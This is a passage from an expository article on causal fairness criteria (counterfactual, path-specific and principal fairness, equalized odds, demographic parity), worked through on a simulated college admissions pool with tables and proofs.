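Spurious effects are zero in the simulation by assumption. According to *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025), Plečko and Bareinboim reject the practice, adopted by Kusner and colleagues, of treating group membership as uncaused. They allow other factors to be correlated with group and to affect the outcome, and they regard the resulting spurious effects as legally admissible. In a real applicant pool, the region where a family has lived for generations might be related both to a child's race and to the quality of the local schools. Part of the gap classified as indirect in the simulation would then count as spurious, and an auditor who accepts spurious effects would excuse it.

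### One cut-off, several verdicts

An analyst can produce most of the definitions in this family by choosing which causal routes from group membership to the decision to forbid, and which observed facts to hold fixed when picking the people to compare. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows this by writing earlier definitions as special cases of one formula. If the analyst holds nothing fixed, the definition uses an average over everyone. Holding group and features fixed gives a test for each kind of applicant.

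The choices matter a great deal for the simulated college:

| Requirement | Single cut-off of 56 | Cut-offs of 59 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No direct effect | met | broken |
| No effect through coaching, for each group and score | broken | broken |
| No total effect, averaged over everyone | broken | met |
| Counterfactual fairness, for each group and score | broken | broken |

The third requirement is equivalent to demographic parity here because nothing in the model causes group membership, so the admission rate if everyone were in the target group equals the actual rate for target applicants. Kusner and colleagues warn against settling for averages like this one, since a rule could strongly favour half the population, strongly harm the other half, and still show no average effect. This is a good reason to test each kind of applicant separately, though in the simulation that stricter test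 is the one that rules out both sets of cut-offs.

Deciding which routes to allow is harder. A college could allow the preparation route and forbid the coaching route, as in Nilforoshan and colleagues' example. A critic could reply that target applicants didn't choose their schools, so a rule that penalises them for weak preparation passes on the same injustice. A defender of the single cut-off could call both routes legitimate, arguing that a college is responsible for how it treats applications and not for what happened before they arrived.

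We can't choose between these positions using mathematics alone. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) says that the answer depends on the domain and on what the variables mean, and Nabi and Shpitser treat human intuition as the standard for judging a definition. That is reasonable, but it means that a finding of path-specific fairness is only as persuasive as the argument for which routes are forbidden. A college that wants to keep its single cut-off can declare every route through the score legitimate, and its rule will pass without changing who gets in.

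Coaching is also hard to separate from preparation in practice. In the diagram, opportunity is one variable with two arrows, and the equations specify exactly how much each contributes. But a real school teaches algebra and test technique in the same lessons, so even people who agree that coaching is unfair and preparation is fair might disagree about where one stops and the other begins.

### Predictors for equal opportunity and affirmative action

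A second study with simulated admissions, Wang, Sridhar and Blei's *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (2019), builds a predictor for each side of this disagreement. Both are adjusted versions of a predictor that has learned from past decisions, which may have been discriminatory. The "equal opportunity" version gives people the same chance regardless of a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. The "affirmative action" version is also meant to repair historical disadvantage. A later version of the paper, *Adjusting Machine Learning Decisions for Equal Opportunity and Counterfactual Fairness* (2023), reports the trade-off between accuracy and fairness on data about admissions, income, credit and recidivism.

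Suppose a past committee reviewing the pool of 300 favoured the comparison group at every score, with the admission rates in the third column below. A simple equal-opportunity adjustment gives each score the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by the groups' shares of the pool. For a high score, the adjusted rate is ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 60% = 80%. An affirmative-action adjustment then averages these new rates over the scores the applicant would have had in each group, using the same weights.

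| Applicants | Number | Past committee | Equal opportunity | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, high score | 120 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Comparison, low score | 80 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Target, high score | 30 | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Target, low score | 70 | 0% | 20% | 37% |
| Target students admitted | | 18 | 38 | 50 |

The last column is calculated from three types of applicant. Those who would score high in either group have an 80% chance of admission, and those who would score low in either group have a 20% chance. Those whose score depends on their upbringing have a ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60% chance. The college can't fully tell the types apart, so it averages their chances. High-scoring comparison applicants are half the first type and half the third, so their chance is 70%. All three policies fill the 150 seats.

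The equal-opportunity column removes the direct effect but leaves the scores unchanged. The affirmative-action column also offsets the influence of upbringing on the scores, so a target applicant has at least as good a chance as a comparison applicant with the same score. The first adjustment would be enough for someone who objects only to biased committees, but someone who also objects to unequal schools would want the second.

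The affirmative-action column satisfies the original form of counterfactual fairness, since each type has the same chance in either group. It fails the form that Nilforoshan and colleagues use. High-scoring applicants in the comparison group have a 70% chance. If they were in the target group, the committee would see only their new scores and would have to guess their types again. Half of them would still score high and have an 80% chance, while the other half would score low and have a 37% chance, for an average of 59%.

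Both adjustments also preserve the past committee's aims. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' approach selects the fair policy that agrees most closely with an existing one, whereas their own simulation selects the fair policy with the highest utility. If the past committee gave little weight to whether students would graduate, a faithful adjustment of its decisions will also give this little weight.

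## Why counterfactual fairness can require an admissions lottery

A committee that sees only group and score can usually satisfy the decision form of counterfactual fairness only by giving every applicant the same chance of admission. The pool of 300 applicants is small enough for this to be proved by hand.

### Four equations for 300 applicants

Let p and q be the admission chances of high-scoring and low-scoring comparison applicants, and let r and s be the same chances for target applicants. Each set of applicants must have the chance it would have had, on average, with the other group's upbringing:

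| Applicants | Scores with the other upbringing | Fairness equation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, high score | half high, half low | p = ½r + ½s |
| Comparison, low score | all low | q = s |
| Target, high score | all high | r = p |
| Target, low score | 3/7 high, 4/7 low | s = 3/7 p + 4/7 q |

Since r = p, the first equation becomes p = ½p + ½s, so p = s. The second gives q = s. All four chances are therefore equal, and the last equation also holds. With 150 seats, everyone has a 50% chance, and the college can expect 90 graduates instead of the 120 it would get by admitting the high scorers.

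The college cannot give high scorers even a small advantage. Suppose that in both groups, high scorers have a 60% chance of admission and low scorers 40%. High-scoring comparison applicants would have had an average chance of only 50% if they had been in the target group. The college can close that gap by raising low-scoring target applicants to 60%. But low-scoring comparison applicants, still at 40%, would then have had a 60% chance in the target group, so the college has to raise them too, which gives every applicant the same chance.

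### The general proof

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the result for any finite set of visible features in their Theorem 2, which reappears as Theorem 11 in the 2023 work. Take the features x* with the highest admission chance, and suppose they belong to a comparison applicant. Fairness requires

d(x*) = Σ d(x) · Pr(X(target) = x | X = x*),

where the sum runs over all features x possible in the target group, and X(target) is what the applicant's features would have been in that group. The right side is an average of chances, none of which is higher than d(x*). An average can equal the maximum only if everything in it equals the maximum. So if people with features x* could have ended up with any score in the target group, every target applicant has the chance d(x*).

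Fairness requires every other comparison applicant's chance of admission to equal an average of target applicants' chances. Those chances are all d(x*), so every applicant's chance is d(x*).

The full theorem allows for a visible feature Z that group membership doesn't affect. It has two conditions:

1. An applicant's Z would be the same in either group.
2. Among applicants with any given features, a positive share would have had any other features possible in the other group, provided Z is the same.

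The admission chance can then depend only on Z. Nilforoshan and colleagues give age as an example. Suppose the committee also sees applicants' ages, and age has no causal connection with group. The college can then admit all the 19-year-olds and reject all the 18-year-olds, but it cannot favor a 19-year-old who scored 90 over one who scored 40. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe this as a largely unintended consequence of the mathematics, which seems right, since few people would object to a college using test scores but approve of it using age.

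The second condition is stricter than necessary. The pool of 300 doesn't meet it, because no low-scoring comparison applicant would have scored high in the target group. A lottery is still required because the equations link the four sets of applicants in a chain, from low-scoring comparison applicants to low-scoring target applicants, then to high-scoring comparison applicants, and then to high-scoring target applicants. A college can avoid the lottery only if one of these links is missing.

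### Removing the interaction

The argument for a lottery fails if group membership affects everyone's score in the same way. Without the product term in the score equation, moving to the target group would lower every comparison applicant's score by exactly 8 points.

Suppose the college then sets cut-offs of 58 for the comparison group and 50 for the target group. A comparison applicant who scores 63 is admitted, and would also have been admitted as a target applicant, with a score of 55. A comparison applicant who scores 57 is rejected, and would also have been rejected as a target applicant, with a score of 49. The policy is counterfactually fair because no applicant's admission depends on their group.

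The admission rates are equal too. Without the product term, scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 11.4 and means of 58 and 50. Each group's cut-off is its mean score, so exactly half of each group is admitted, which fills the seats at b = ½.

The policy is also on the Pareto frontier. In this version of the model, comparison applicants who score 58 have an average preparation of 1 and about a 70% chance of graduating if admitted. Target applicants who score 50 have an average preparation of 0 and a 50% chance. A college with λ = 0.2 values an applicant of either kind equally, and chances rise with score in both groups, so that college would choose exactly these cut-offs with no fairness constraint. No feasible policy can dominate them, because this college would prefer them to any alternative.

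Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but reply that such uniform effects "would seem to be the exception rather than the rule", since test scores probably depend on race in complex ways that differ from person to person. This is surely true of real applicants. But the exception covers slightly more than a constant shift. People with the same score only need to have the same counterfactual score, which is what Zhang and colleagues assumed about patients' pain measurements. For example, if the drop were 5 points for everyone who scored 50 and 12 for everyone who scored 80, the college could still match its cut-offs.

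### How much variation it takes

In the published simulation, the scores a person would get in each of the two groups have a correlation of 0.994, calculated from the simulation's equations. If the college uses cut-offs of 59 and 50 for the two groups, about 97% of applicants would get the same decision in either group. Exact counterfactual fairness still rules out this policy and requires the lottery.

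The theorem still applies when the product term is small. With a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 1, changing group would shift nearly every score by almost exactly the same amount, and suitable cut-offs would treat all but about 40 of the 100,000 applicants alike in both worlds. But a few applicants at every score would still have shifted by an unusual amount, so counterfactual fairness rules out cut-offs unless the coefficient is exactly zero.

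The obvious way to avoid a lottery is to allow some tolerance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider only exact equality, but say that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate constraints. Whether a tolerance would avoid the lottery depends on what it covers. A rule that lets up to 5% of decisions depend on group would permit the cut-offs of 59 and 50, but the same limit applied at every score would not, because an applicant just above a cut-off would have had roughly an even chance of missing it in the other group. Any college that uses cut-offs will have such applicants, and it isn't obvious that they suffer discrimination that a lottery would remedy.

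### Two readings of path-specific fairness

Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the same theorem to path-specific fairness. For the coaching route, they say the college must again admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score or group. Their definition and proof don't quite match here.

In the worked example, as in the earlier coaching calculation, the committee sees the applicant's counterfactual score but actual group. The general algorithm in the appendix gives the same result. In the proof, however, the counterfactual applicant belongs to the other group, and the committee applies that group's admission chances.

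If the group label stays the same, the argument works only within each group. Group now plays the role in the theorem that age played before. In the pool of 300, suppose that all the changes in score come from coaching. The equations for comparison applicants become p = ½p + ½q and q = q, so p = q. For target applicants they are r = r and s = 3/7 r + 4/7 s, so r = s. The college must therefore hold a lottery within each group, but no equation links p to r, so it can choose different rates, such as 100% for target applicants and 25% for comparison applicants.

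This changes the best policy. In the full simulation with λ = ¼, a randomly chosen target applicant is worth 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 to the college, and a randomly chosen comparison applicant is worth 0.675. With half as many seats as applicants, the college would admit the whole target group and a randomly chosen quarter of the comparison group, rather than admit every applicant with probability ½.

The claim that everybody must face a single lottery therefore holds only on the reading in which the label changes. The weaker claim, that scores can't affect decisions within a group, holds on both readings. The resulting policy is also strongly Pareto dominated on both, because the college could admit the same number from each group by score and get more graduates.

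Keeping the label seems closer to the purpose of the definition. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that a college might want to consider race directly for affirmative action while guarding against bias in the test. That is possible only if the two groups can have different admission rates. This does not affect counterfactual fairness, which changes an applicant's group along every causal path, including the direct arrow to the decision.

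### The dispute over demographic parity

Every counterfactually fair policy so far has also had equal admission rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are more or less the same.

In the simulated college, a counterfactually fair policy must admit both groups at the same rate. Averaging the fairness equation over all comparison applicants shows that their admission rate equals the rate they would have had as target applicants. Because group is independent of the random terms, target applicants actually have this same rate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of the Berkeley case in which nothing influences both sex and the other variables. Unequal rates are therefore enough to show that a policy isn't counterfactually fair.

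For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity and treat its output as an estimate of the person's hidden background terms. They then define a new predictor that reports this estimate. Changing someone's group doesn't change the background terms, so the prediction stays the same and the new predictor is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem seems to contradict this, but respond that the theorem takes the causal model as given, whereas they choose their own.

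Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that this confuses a mathematical construct with a cause. Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017, gives a counterexample in which a predictor measures how many standard deviations each person's score is above or below their own group's mean. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a person's actual score and the score they would have had in the other group. If the correlation is 0.8, someone one standard deviation above the mean in one group would on average be only 0.8 above it in the other, and the prediction would change. No experiment can measure that correlation, because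 nobody has both scores.

The additive admissions model, which has no product term, is the special case in which the correlation is 1. Cut-offs that admit half of each group are then counterfactually fair. Silva discusses a similar case and concludes that it shows only that strong causal assumptions can make parity imply counterfactual fairness. Even that overstates the link between the two, because a college in the additive model could admit the top half of the comparison group and a random half of the target group. The rates would be equal, but a comparison applicant with 75 would be certain of a place but would have had only a 50% chance in the target group.

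Silva points out that counterfactual fairness can fail to imply parity if a predictor uses something that precedes group membership and is correlated with it, such as the region an applicant's family comes from, and that the implication doesn't carry over to path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness.

Silva is right about the definition. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction should still worry an auditor, because a college free to choose its own causal model can get approval for almost any policy with equal rates. They also want fair predictions to preserve the order of people within each group. In their experiments, two simple parity methods did this, while three existing methods for counterfactual fairness changed the order considerably. Silva disputes how they implemented those methods. But order matters for the simulated college, because every policy on its frontier admits people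 in order of score within each group, which a lottery cannot do.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove a more exact result, that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity among people with the same underlying ability. They assume that ability can be worked out exactly from a person's group and other features, and they redraw the luck in the person's record when they change the group. The simulated committee couldn't use this result as it stands, because preparation can't be worked out exactly from a single score.

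### Using inferred background terms

So would a committee that knew more still need a lottery? In the original definition, Kusner and colleagues let a predictor use the random terms of the causal model. In the pool of 300, these terms amount to three types of applicant:

| Type | Comparison | Target | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score with either upbringing | 60 | 30 | all 90 |
| High score only with the comparison upbringing | 60 | 30 | 60 of 90, by lot |
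| Low score with either upbringing | 80 | 40 | none |

If the committee could see the types, it could use the policy in the last column. That policy is counterfactually fair because type doesn't depend on group. It admits 50 target students, and 112 of all the students it admits are expected to graduate. It is on the frontier because it admits all the high-scoring target applicants, 20 low-scoring ones and 100 high-scoring comparison applicants. The lottery theorem therefore depends as much on the committee being unable to see the types as on the fairness requirement.

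But the committee can't see the types. If it gives each applicant the average chance of admission for their group and score, high-scoring applicants in the comparison group have an 83% chance, but their chance would have averaged only 64% had they been in the target group. This policy fails the decision form of the definition for the same reason the affirmative-action adjustment did.

Silva also objects that critics misuse the definition, which constrains predictions and was never meant to allocate a limited number of places. On his view, a college can combine fair predictions with other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background, when it decides whom to admit. He accepts that the 2017 paper used "prediction" and "decision" loosely, and Nilforoshan and colleagues say they follow that paper in applying the definition to decisions. His narrower interpretation avoids the lottery, but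 it also means a college with a counterfactually fair predictor can't say its admissions decisions are counterfactually fair, which is presumably what applicants care about.

### Conditioning on fewer features

The theorem also requires the fairness equation to hold for every combination of group and score. Some versions of path-specific fairness are weaker and only compare averages over larger sets of applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that their lottery theorem doesn't cover these versions, though they prove that the resulting policies are still usually dominated.

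That second proof requires at least two categories of applicant that both groups can fall into, such as scores above and below 55. The college has only two cut-offs, and once it chooses one, the number of seats determines the other. It can choose that first cut-off to satisfy one equation, but a further equation will hold only by coincidence.

With no categories, only one equation remains, and for total effects in this model it is demographic parity. Cut-offs of about 59 and 50 satisfy it and are on the frontier. The college therefore avoids a lottery, but it gives up the promise to individuals that made counterfactual fairness attractive.

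### What fairness costs in accuracy

Researchers who build predictors often report that counterfactual fairness is fairly cheap, which is hard to square with a lottery. Some of the difference comes from their assumptions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derive the most accurate fair predictor when each person has exactly one possible counterfactual. It averages the best prediction for the person as they are and the best prediction for the person in the other group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. For squared error, the unavoidable cost is

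σ_A² · E[(difference between the two predictions)²],

where σ_A² is the variance of group membership, or 2/9 in the simulation.

The additive admissions model fits this assumption. A comparison applicant who scores 58 has a 70% chance of graduating. As a target applicant, the same person would have scored 50 and had a 50% chance, so the fair prediction is ⅔ × 70% + ⅓ × 50%, or about 63%, in either group. Ranking everyone by this prediction and admitting the top half reproduces the cut-offs of 58 and 50. With the product term restored, an applicant has many possible counterfactual scores, and the formula no longer applies. Zhou and colleagues expect their method to work reasonably well when the assumption is nearly true. That is plausible for a correlation of 0.994 if the college accepts approximate fairness.

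Generali Lince and colleagues tested their own method on the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues used. They inferred each student's ability with a similar causal model and removed about 99% of the measured unfairness, while increasing prediction error by 5%. A method that enforced ordinary parity increased the error by the same amount but left about 9% of the unfairness. They also prove that the extra error of an approximately fair predictor can't shrink faster than roughly the inverse cube root of the sample size, so a college needs about eight times as much data to halve it.

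The fair predictor does worse on their artificial data, where a hidden ability raises a measured feature in one group and lowers it in the other. Its error there is 101 times that of the unconstrained predictor, partly because the unconstrained predictor is almost perfect. But the fair predictor's error is about 0.58, only slightly lower than the roughly 0.65 from always guessing the average. The loss of accuracy evidently depends much more on how group membership affects people than on the choice of algorithm.

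Other recent work avoids the cost by changing the task or the definition:

- *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports that one neural-network method achieves counterfactual fairness with little loss of accuracy, but an insurer can quote everyone a price and doesn't have to turn one customer away to accept another.
- *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) leaves the original predictor's accuracy untouched because it adjusts only the set of plausible answers reported around each prediction. An admissions office would still have to choose.
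- Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, stay within half a percentage point of the original accuracy on three standard datasets. Their method averages the predictions for the two group labels and leaves all other features as they are. A college that did this would keep every applicant's actual score, so the single cut-off of 56 would pass.

*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) describes the result closest to an admissions lottery. Its training objective adds a penalty for unfairness to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. As the weight on unfairness grows without limit, the model can become perfectly fair but useless by learning to give everyone the same prediction.

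All these losses are measured against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves that, under certain kinds of selection bias in the training data, the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one in the unbiased population. A college whose past records left out many capable target applicants might therefore lose less than it seems to. This doesn't apply to the simulated college, because the equations directly give every applicant's chance of graduating.

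## Definitions that compare applicants by how they would fare if admitted

Counterfactual predictive parity, counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness keep each applicant's group and score fixed. They compare groups based on whether applicants would graduate if admitted and, for principal fairness, also whether they would graduate if rejected.

### Two criteria from risk assessment

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, proposed counterfactual versions of predictive parity and equalized odds for tools that estimate how likely a bad outcome is if nobody steps in. Their main application was a child welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Nilforoshan and colleagues rewrote the criteria for admissions:

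- Counterfactual predictive parity: Pr(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0, A = a₁) = Pr(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0, A = a₀)
- Counterfactual equalized odds: Pr(D = 1 | Y(1) = y, A = a₁) = Pr(D = 1 | Y(1) = y, A = a₀), for y = 1 and y = 0

Predictive parity compares rejected applicants. If 40% of the rejected target applicants would have graduated had they been admitted, the same must be true of 40% of the rejected comparison applicants. Equalized odds compares admission rates among applicants who would have the same outcome if admitted. If the college admits 60% of the comparison applicants who would graduate, it must admit 60% of the target applicants who would. It must also admit the same share of each group's applicants who wouldn't graduate, though that share can be lower than 60%.

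The original versions used Y(0), the outcome without intervention, because tutors and social workers should go to people who would do badly without them. Colleges mostly admit people who will do well if admitted, so the versions for admissions use Y(1), the outcome if admitted. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that their results carry over to versions with Y(0), but a college that used those would be treating admission as a form of help.

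Coston and colleagues use an example to show why recorded outcomes aren't good enough for judging whether a model is biased. A model predicts which pupils will fail an exam, so that teachers can assign tutors. Suppose everyone with a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Even a model that perfectly identifies who would fail without a tutor will appear to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged got tutors and passed. An auditor who relied on the exam results would wrongly call the model biased.

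Correcting for an apparent bias of this kind can create a real one. In a simulation, Coston and colleagues gave two groups the same risks but made one more likely to receive help. Measured against what would have happened without help, their model's false negative rate (averaged over its risk scores) was initially 0.50 in both groups. After they applied a standard method that equalizes error rates on recorded outcomes, the rate rose to 0.58 in the group that had received more help and 0.64 in the group that had received less.

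They also give a reason for not using counterfactual fairness to assign tutors to students who are likely to fail. A girl may be likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the school treated her as if she had been a boy all along, it might decide she doesn't need a tutor. In admissions the same adjustment would help her, because it would make her look like a stronger candidate.

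Coston and colleagues suggest predictive parity for cases where groups differ in need, so that equal rates of intervention would make little sense. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, prefer equalized odds because of its link to disparate impact. Unlike predictive parity, equalized odds guarantees that people with the same prospects receive the same treatment on average in each group, provided officials base their decisions only on the score and on information that is unrelated to group or score among people with the same prospects.

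In their tutoring example, 60% of the minority pupils who need a tutor get one before the school adopts a model, compared with 40% of the majority pupils who need one. The model satisfies ordinary equalized odds, flagging 80% of pupils who fail and 10% of those who pass in each group. If tutoring always works, the tutored pupils have all passed, so the model flags 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38% of the minority pupils who need help. For the majority the figure is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 80% = 52%. A school that followed the model would cut the share of pupils getting the help they need in the needier group from 60% to 38%, even though the model satisfies equalized odds.

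### Principal fairness and three types of applicant

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, start from the idea that a decision maker shouldn't discriminate between people whom the decision would affect in the same way. They sort people by both potential outcomes and require equal treatment across groups within each type:

Pr(D = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), A = a₁) = Pr(D = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), A = a₀).

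Two yes-or-no outcomes allow four types, but the simulation has only three, because a single random draw settles both outcomes and admission always raises the chance of graduating:

| Type | Random draw | Comparison group | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates either way | up to logistic(M − ½) | 59% | 41% |
| Graduates only if admitted | between the two chances | 8.5% | 9% |
| Never graduates | above logistic(M) | 32.5% | 50% |

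The missing type is applicants who would graduate only if rejected. Imai and Jiang describe a similar type in their criminal justice example, which they call "backlash". These are arrestees who would commit a new crime only if a judge detained them. Assuming no applicant belongs to the missing type makes the shares of the other types much easier to estimate. The assumption is reasonable for most applicants, though a real college could admit someone who would have done better at a less demanding one.

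Equalized odds treats everyone who would graduate if admitted as one group, whereas principal fairness separates those who would graduate only if admitted from those who would graduate anyway. Imai and Jiang use invented numbers to show that decisions can satisfy principal fairness but violate equalized odds in its original form. In their example, a judge detains 80% of the arrestees who would reoffend whether or not they are released and 50% of those who would reoffend only if released, in both of two groups. One group has relatively more arrestees of the first kind, so among all those who would reoffend if released, the judge detains 66% in that group and 62% in the other.

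In the simulation, principal fairness and equalized odds are similar. Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, about 87% of the comparison group and about 82% of the target group would also graduate if rejected. If those shares were equal, any policy that satisfied principal fairness would also satisfy equalized odds.

Mishler and colleagues left definitions that use both potential outcomes out of their framework because nobody observes both for the same person. Imai and Jiang accept that the types are hidden, but think their criterion has an advantage over counterfactual fairness because it doesn't require imagining someone with a different race. Their criterion also permits a rule that uses group membership directly.

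A looser version, conditional principal fairness, compares only applicants who also share some chosen features. If the college chooses test score, every group-blind rule passes, because such a rule gives applicants with the same score the same chance of admission, whatever their type or group. Imai and Jiang themselves warn that conditioning on a good proxy for group membership can let discriminatory rules pass.

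### Inframarginality

A college can apply the same cut-off to everyone and still have error rates that differ between groups. Economists and statisticians call this problem inframarginality. How a college treats applicants at the margin, just above or below the cut-off, shows the standard it applies. But error rates average over all applicants on either side of the cut-off, so they also depend on how each group's chances of doing well if admitted are distributed.

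Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a simple example from policing. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone of either race whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%, which makes it look as if officers apply a lower threshold to black drivers.

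The error can even reverse which group appears to face discrimination. In another of their examples, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both comparisons suggest discrimination against red drivers. The figures are consistent with officers searching red drivers whose chance of carrying contraband is above 30% and blue drivers whose chance is above 35%. But if blue drivers' chances are more spread out, the figures are equally consistent with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which hold blue drivers to the harsher standard.

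Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same pattern in American health survey data. Screening everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes means testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. Among people who don't have diabetes, the rates are 79% and 67%. Thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans would equalize the overall screening rates at 75%, but doctors would miss some Asian patients at fairly high risk and test White patients who would be better off untested. They also prove that the best single threshold violates demographic parity and equal false positive rates for almost every set of risk distributions. The argument extends to all three causal definitions in this family.

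In the full admissions simulation, the single score cut-off of 56 admits about 71% of the comparison applicants who would graduate and 46% of the target applicants who would. Among those who wouldn't graduate, it admits about 37% of comparison applicants and 17% of target applicants. Cut-offs set at exactly the same chance of graduating would be a little higher for the target group, which would widen both gaps. Target applicants who would graduate are admitted less often because they have lower scores, on average, than comparison applicants who would.

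*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes detecting a double standard from such rates by combining two unreliable tests. Under the combined test, a group is judged to face a higher standard only if its members receive favourable decisions less often and those who receive them succeed more often. Gaebler and Goel prove that this inference is correct if the group's share of people at each level of risk rises or falls steadily as the level rises. The condition held approximately in several datasets, including one on law school applicants' chances of passing the bar exam. With the cut-off of 56, target applicants are admitted less often, but about 73% of those admitted would graduate, compared with 80% of those admitted from the comparison group. The two tests give conflicting results, so the combined test finds no discrimination against the target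 group.

The unequal error rates still do harm. The college rejects more than half of the target applicants who would graduate, and having faced the same cut-off as everyone else may not console them. The spread of estimated chances also depends on which information the college chooses to use. Gaebler and Goel note that when decisions are harder to make accurately for one group, decision makers may be ignoring useful information to hide discrimination, as lenders once did when they refused loans to whole neighbourhoods. A college that relied on a test known to be uninformative about one group would deserve the same suspicion. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to examine the evidence behind the cut-off, though it can't show a double standard by itself.

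### Four rules for the pool of 300

The small pool makes the conflicts between the definitions easy to check. High scorers have an 80% chance of graduating if admitted and low scorers 40%. In the comparison group, 0.8 × 120 + 0.4 × 80 = 128 applicants would graduate and 72 wouldn't. In the target group, 0.8 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 52 would and 48 wouldn't. Here are four ways to fill the 150 seats:

- **High scorers only** is the plain cut-off.
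- **Equal rates** admits half of each group, starting with the high scorers.
- **Best equalized-odds rule** admits 75% of high-scoring and 15% of low-scoring comparison applicants, all high-scoring target applicants, and 9/35 of low-scoring ones.
- **Lottery** gives everyone a 50% chance.

| | High scorers only | Equal rates | Best equalized-odds rule | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison admits (high + low) | 120 + 0 | 100 + 0 | 90 + 12 | 60 + 40 |
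| Target admits (high + low) | 30 + 0 | 30 + 20 | 30 + 18 | 15 + 35 |
| Rejected who would graduate: comparison | 32/80 = 40% | 48/100 = 48% | 51.2/98 = 52% | 64/100 = 64% |
| Rejected who would graduate: target | 28/70 = 40% | 20/50 = 40% | 20.8/52 = 40% | 26/50 = 52% |
| Would-be graduates admitted: comparison | 96/128 = 75% | 80/128 = 62.5% | 76.8/128 = 60% | 64/128 = 50% |
| Would-be graduates admitted: target | 24/52 = 46% | 32/52 = 61.5% | 31.2/52 = 60% | 26/52 = 50% |
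| Non-graduates admitted: comparison | 24/72 = 33% | 20/72 = 28% | 25.2/72 = 35% | 36/72 = 50% |
| Non-graduates admitted: target | 6/48 = 12.5% | 18/48 = 37.5% | 16.8/48 = 35% | 24/48 = 50% |

The equalized-odds rule admits as many would-be graduates as the definition allows. Let g be the share of would-be graduates admitted and n the share of non-graduates, both equal across groups. Filling the seats requires 180g + 120n = 150, so raising g lowers n and makes decisions follow scores more closely. The equations give high-scoring target applicants a 5g − 2 chance of admission, which reaches 100% at g = 60%, so g can't go any higher.

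To match its accuracy on the target group, the college has to judge comparison applicants less accurately than it could. It rejects 30 high-scoring comparison applicants while admitting 12 low-scoring ones. Mishler and colleagues build their fair predictors in the same way, by randomly flipping an existing yes-or-no prediction with probabilities that depend on the person's group and the original prediction.

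Principal fairness also requires Y(0), which the pool has lacked so far. Suppose that admission changes the outcome for 10% of applicants at each score, close to the simulation's 9%. These applicants are then a representative tenth of each group, so admitting them at the same rate in every group makes the groups' overall admission rates equal. Only the lottery satisfies the equations for all three types of applicant. (Principal fairness doesn't force a lottery at the simulated college, because it has many more scores.) Counterfactual fairness also allows only the lottery, as the four equations for this pool showed.

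| | High scorers only | Equal rates | Best equalized-odds rule | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictive parity | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Principal fairness | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Counterfactual fairness | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Demographic parity | fails | holds | fails | holds |

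Some of these failures are much worse than others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, measure departures from principal fairness by the largest gap between groups within each type. By that measure, the equalized-odds rule is off by at most 3 percentage points and the plain cut-off by 21 to 30. Mishler and colleagues likewise allow some deviation from equalized odds. The equal-rates rule is off by 1 point for would-be graduates and about 10 for the rest, so it might pass under a lenient tolerance.

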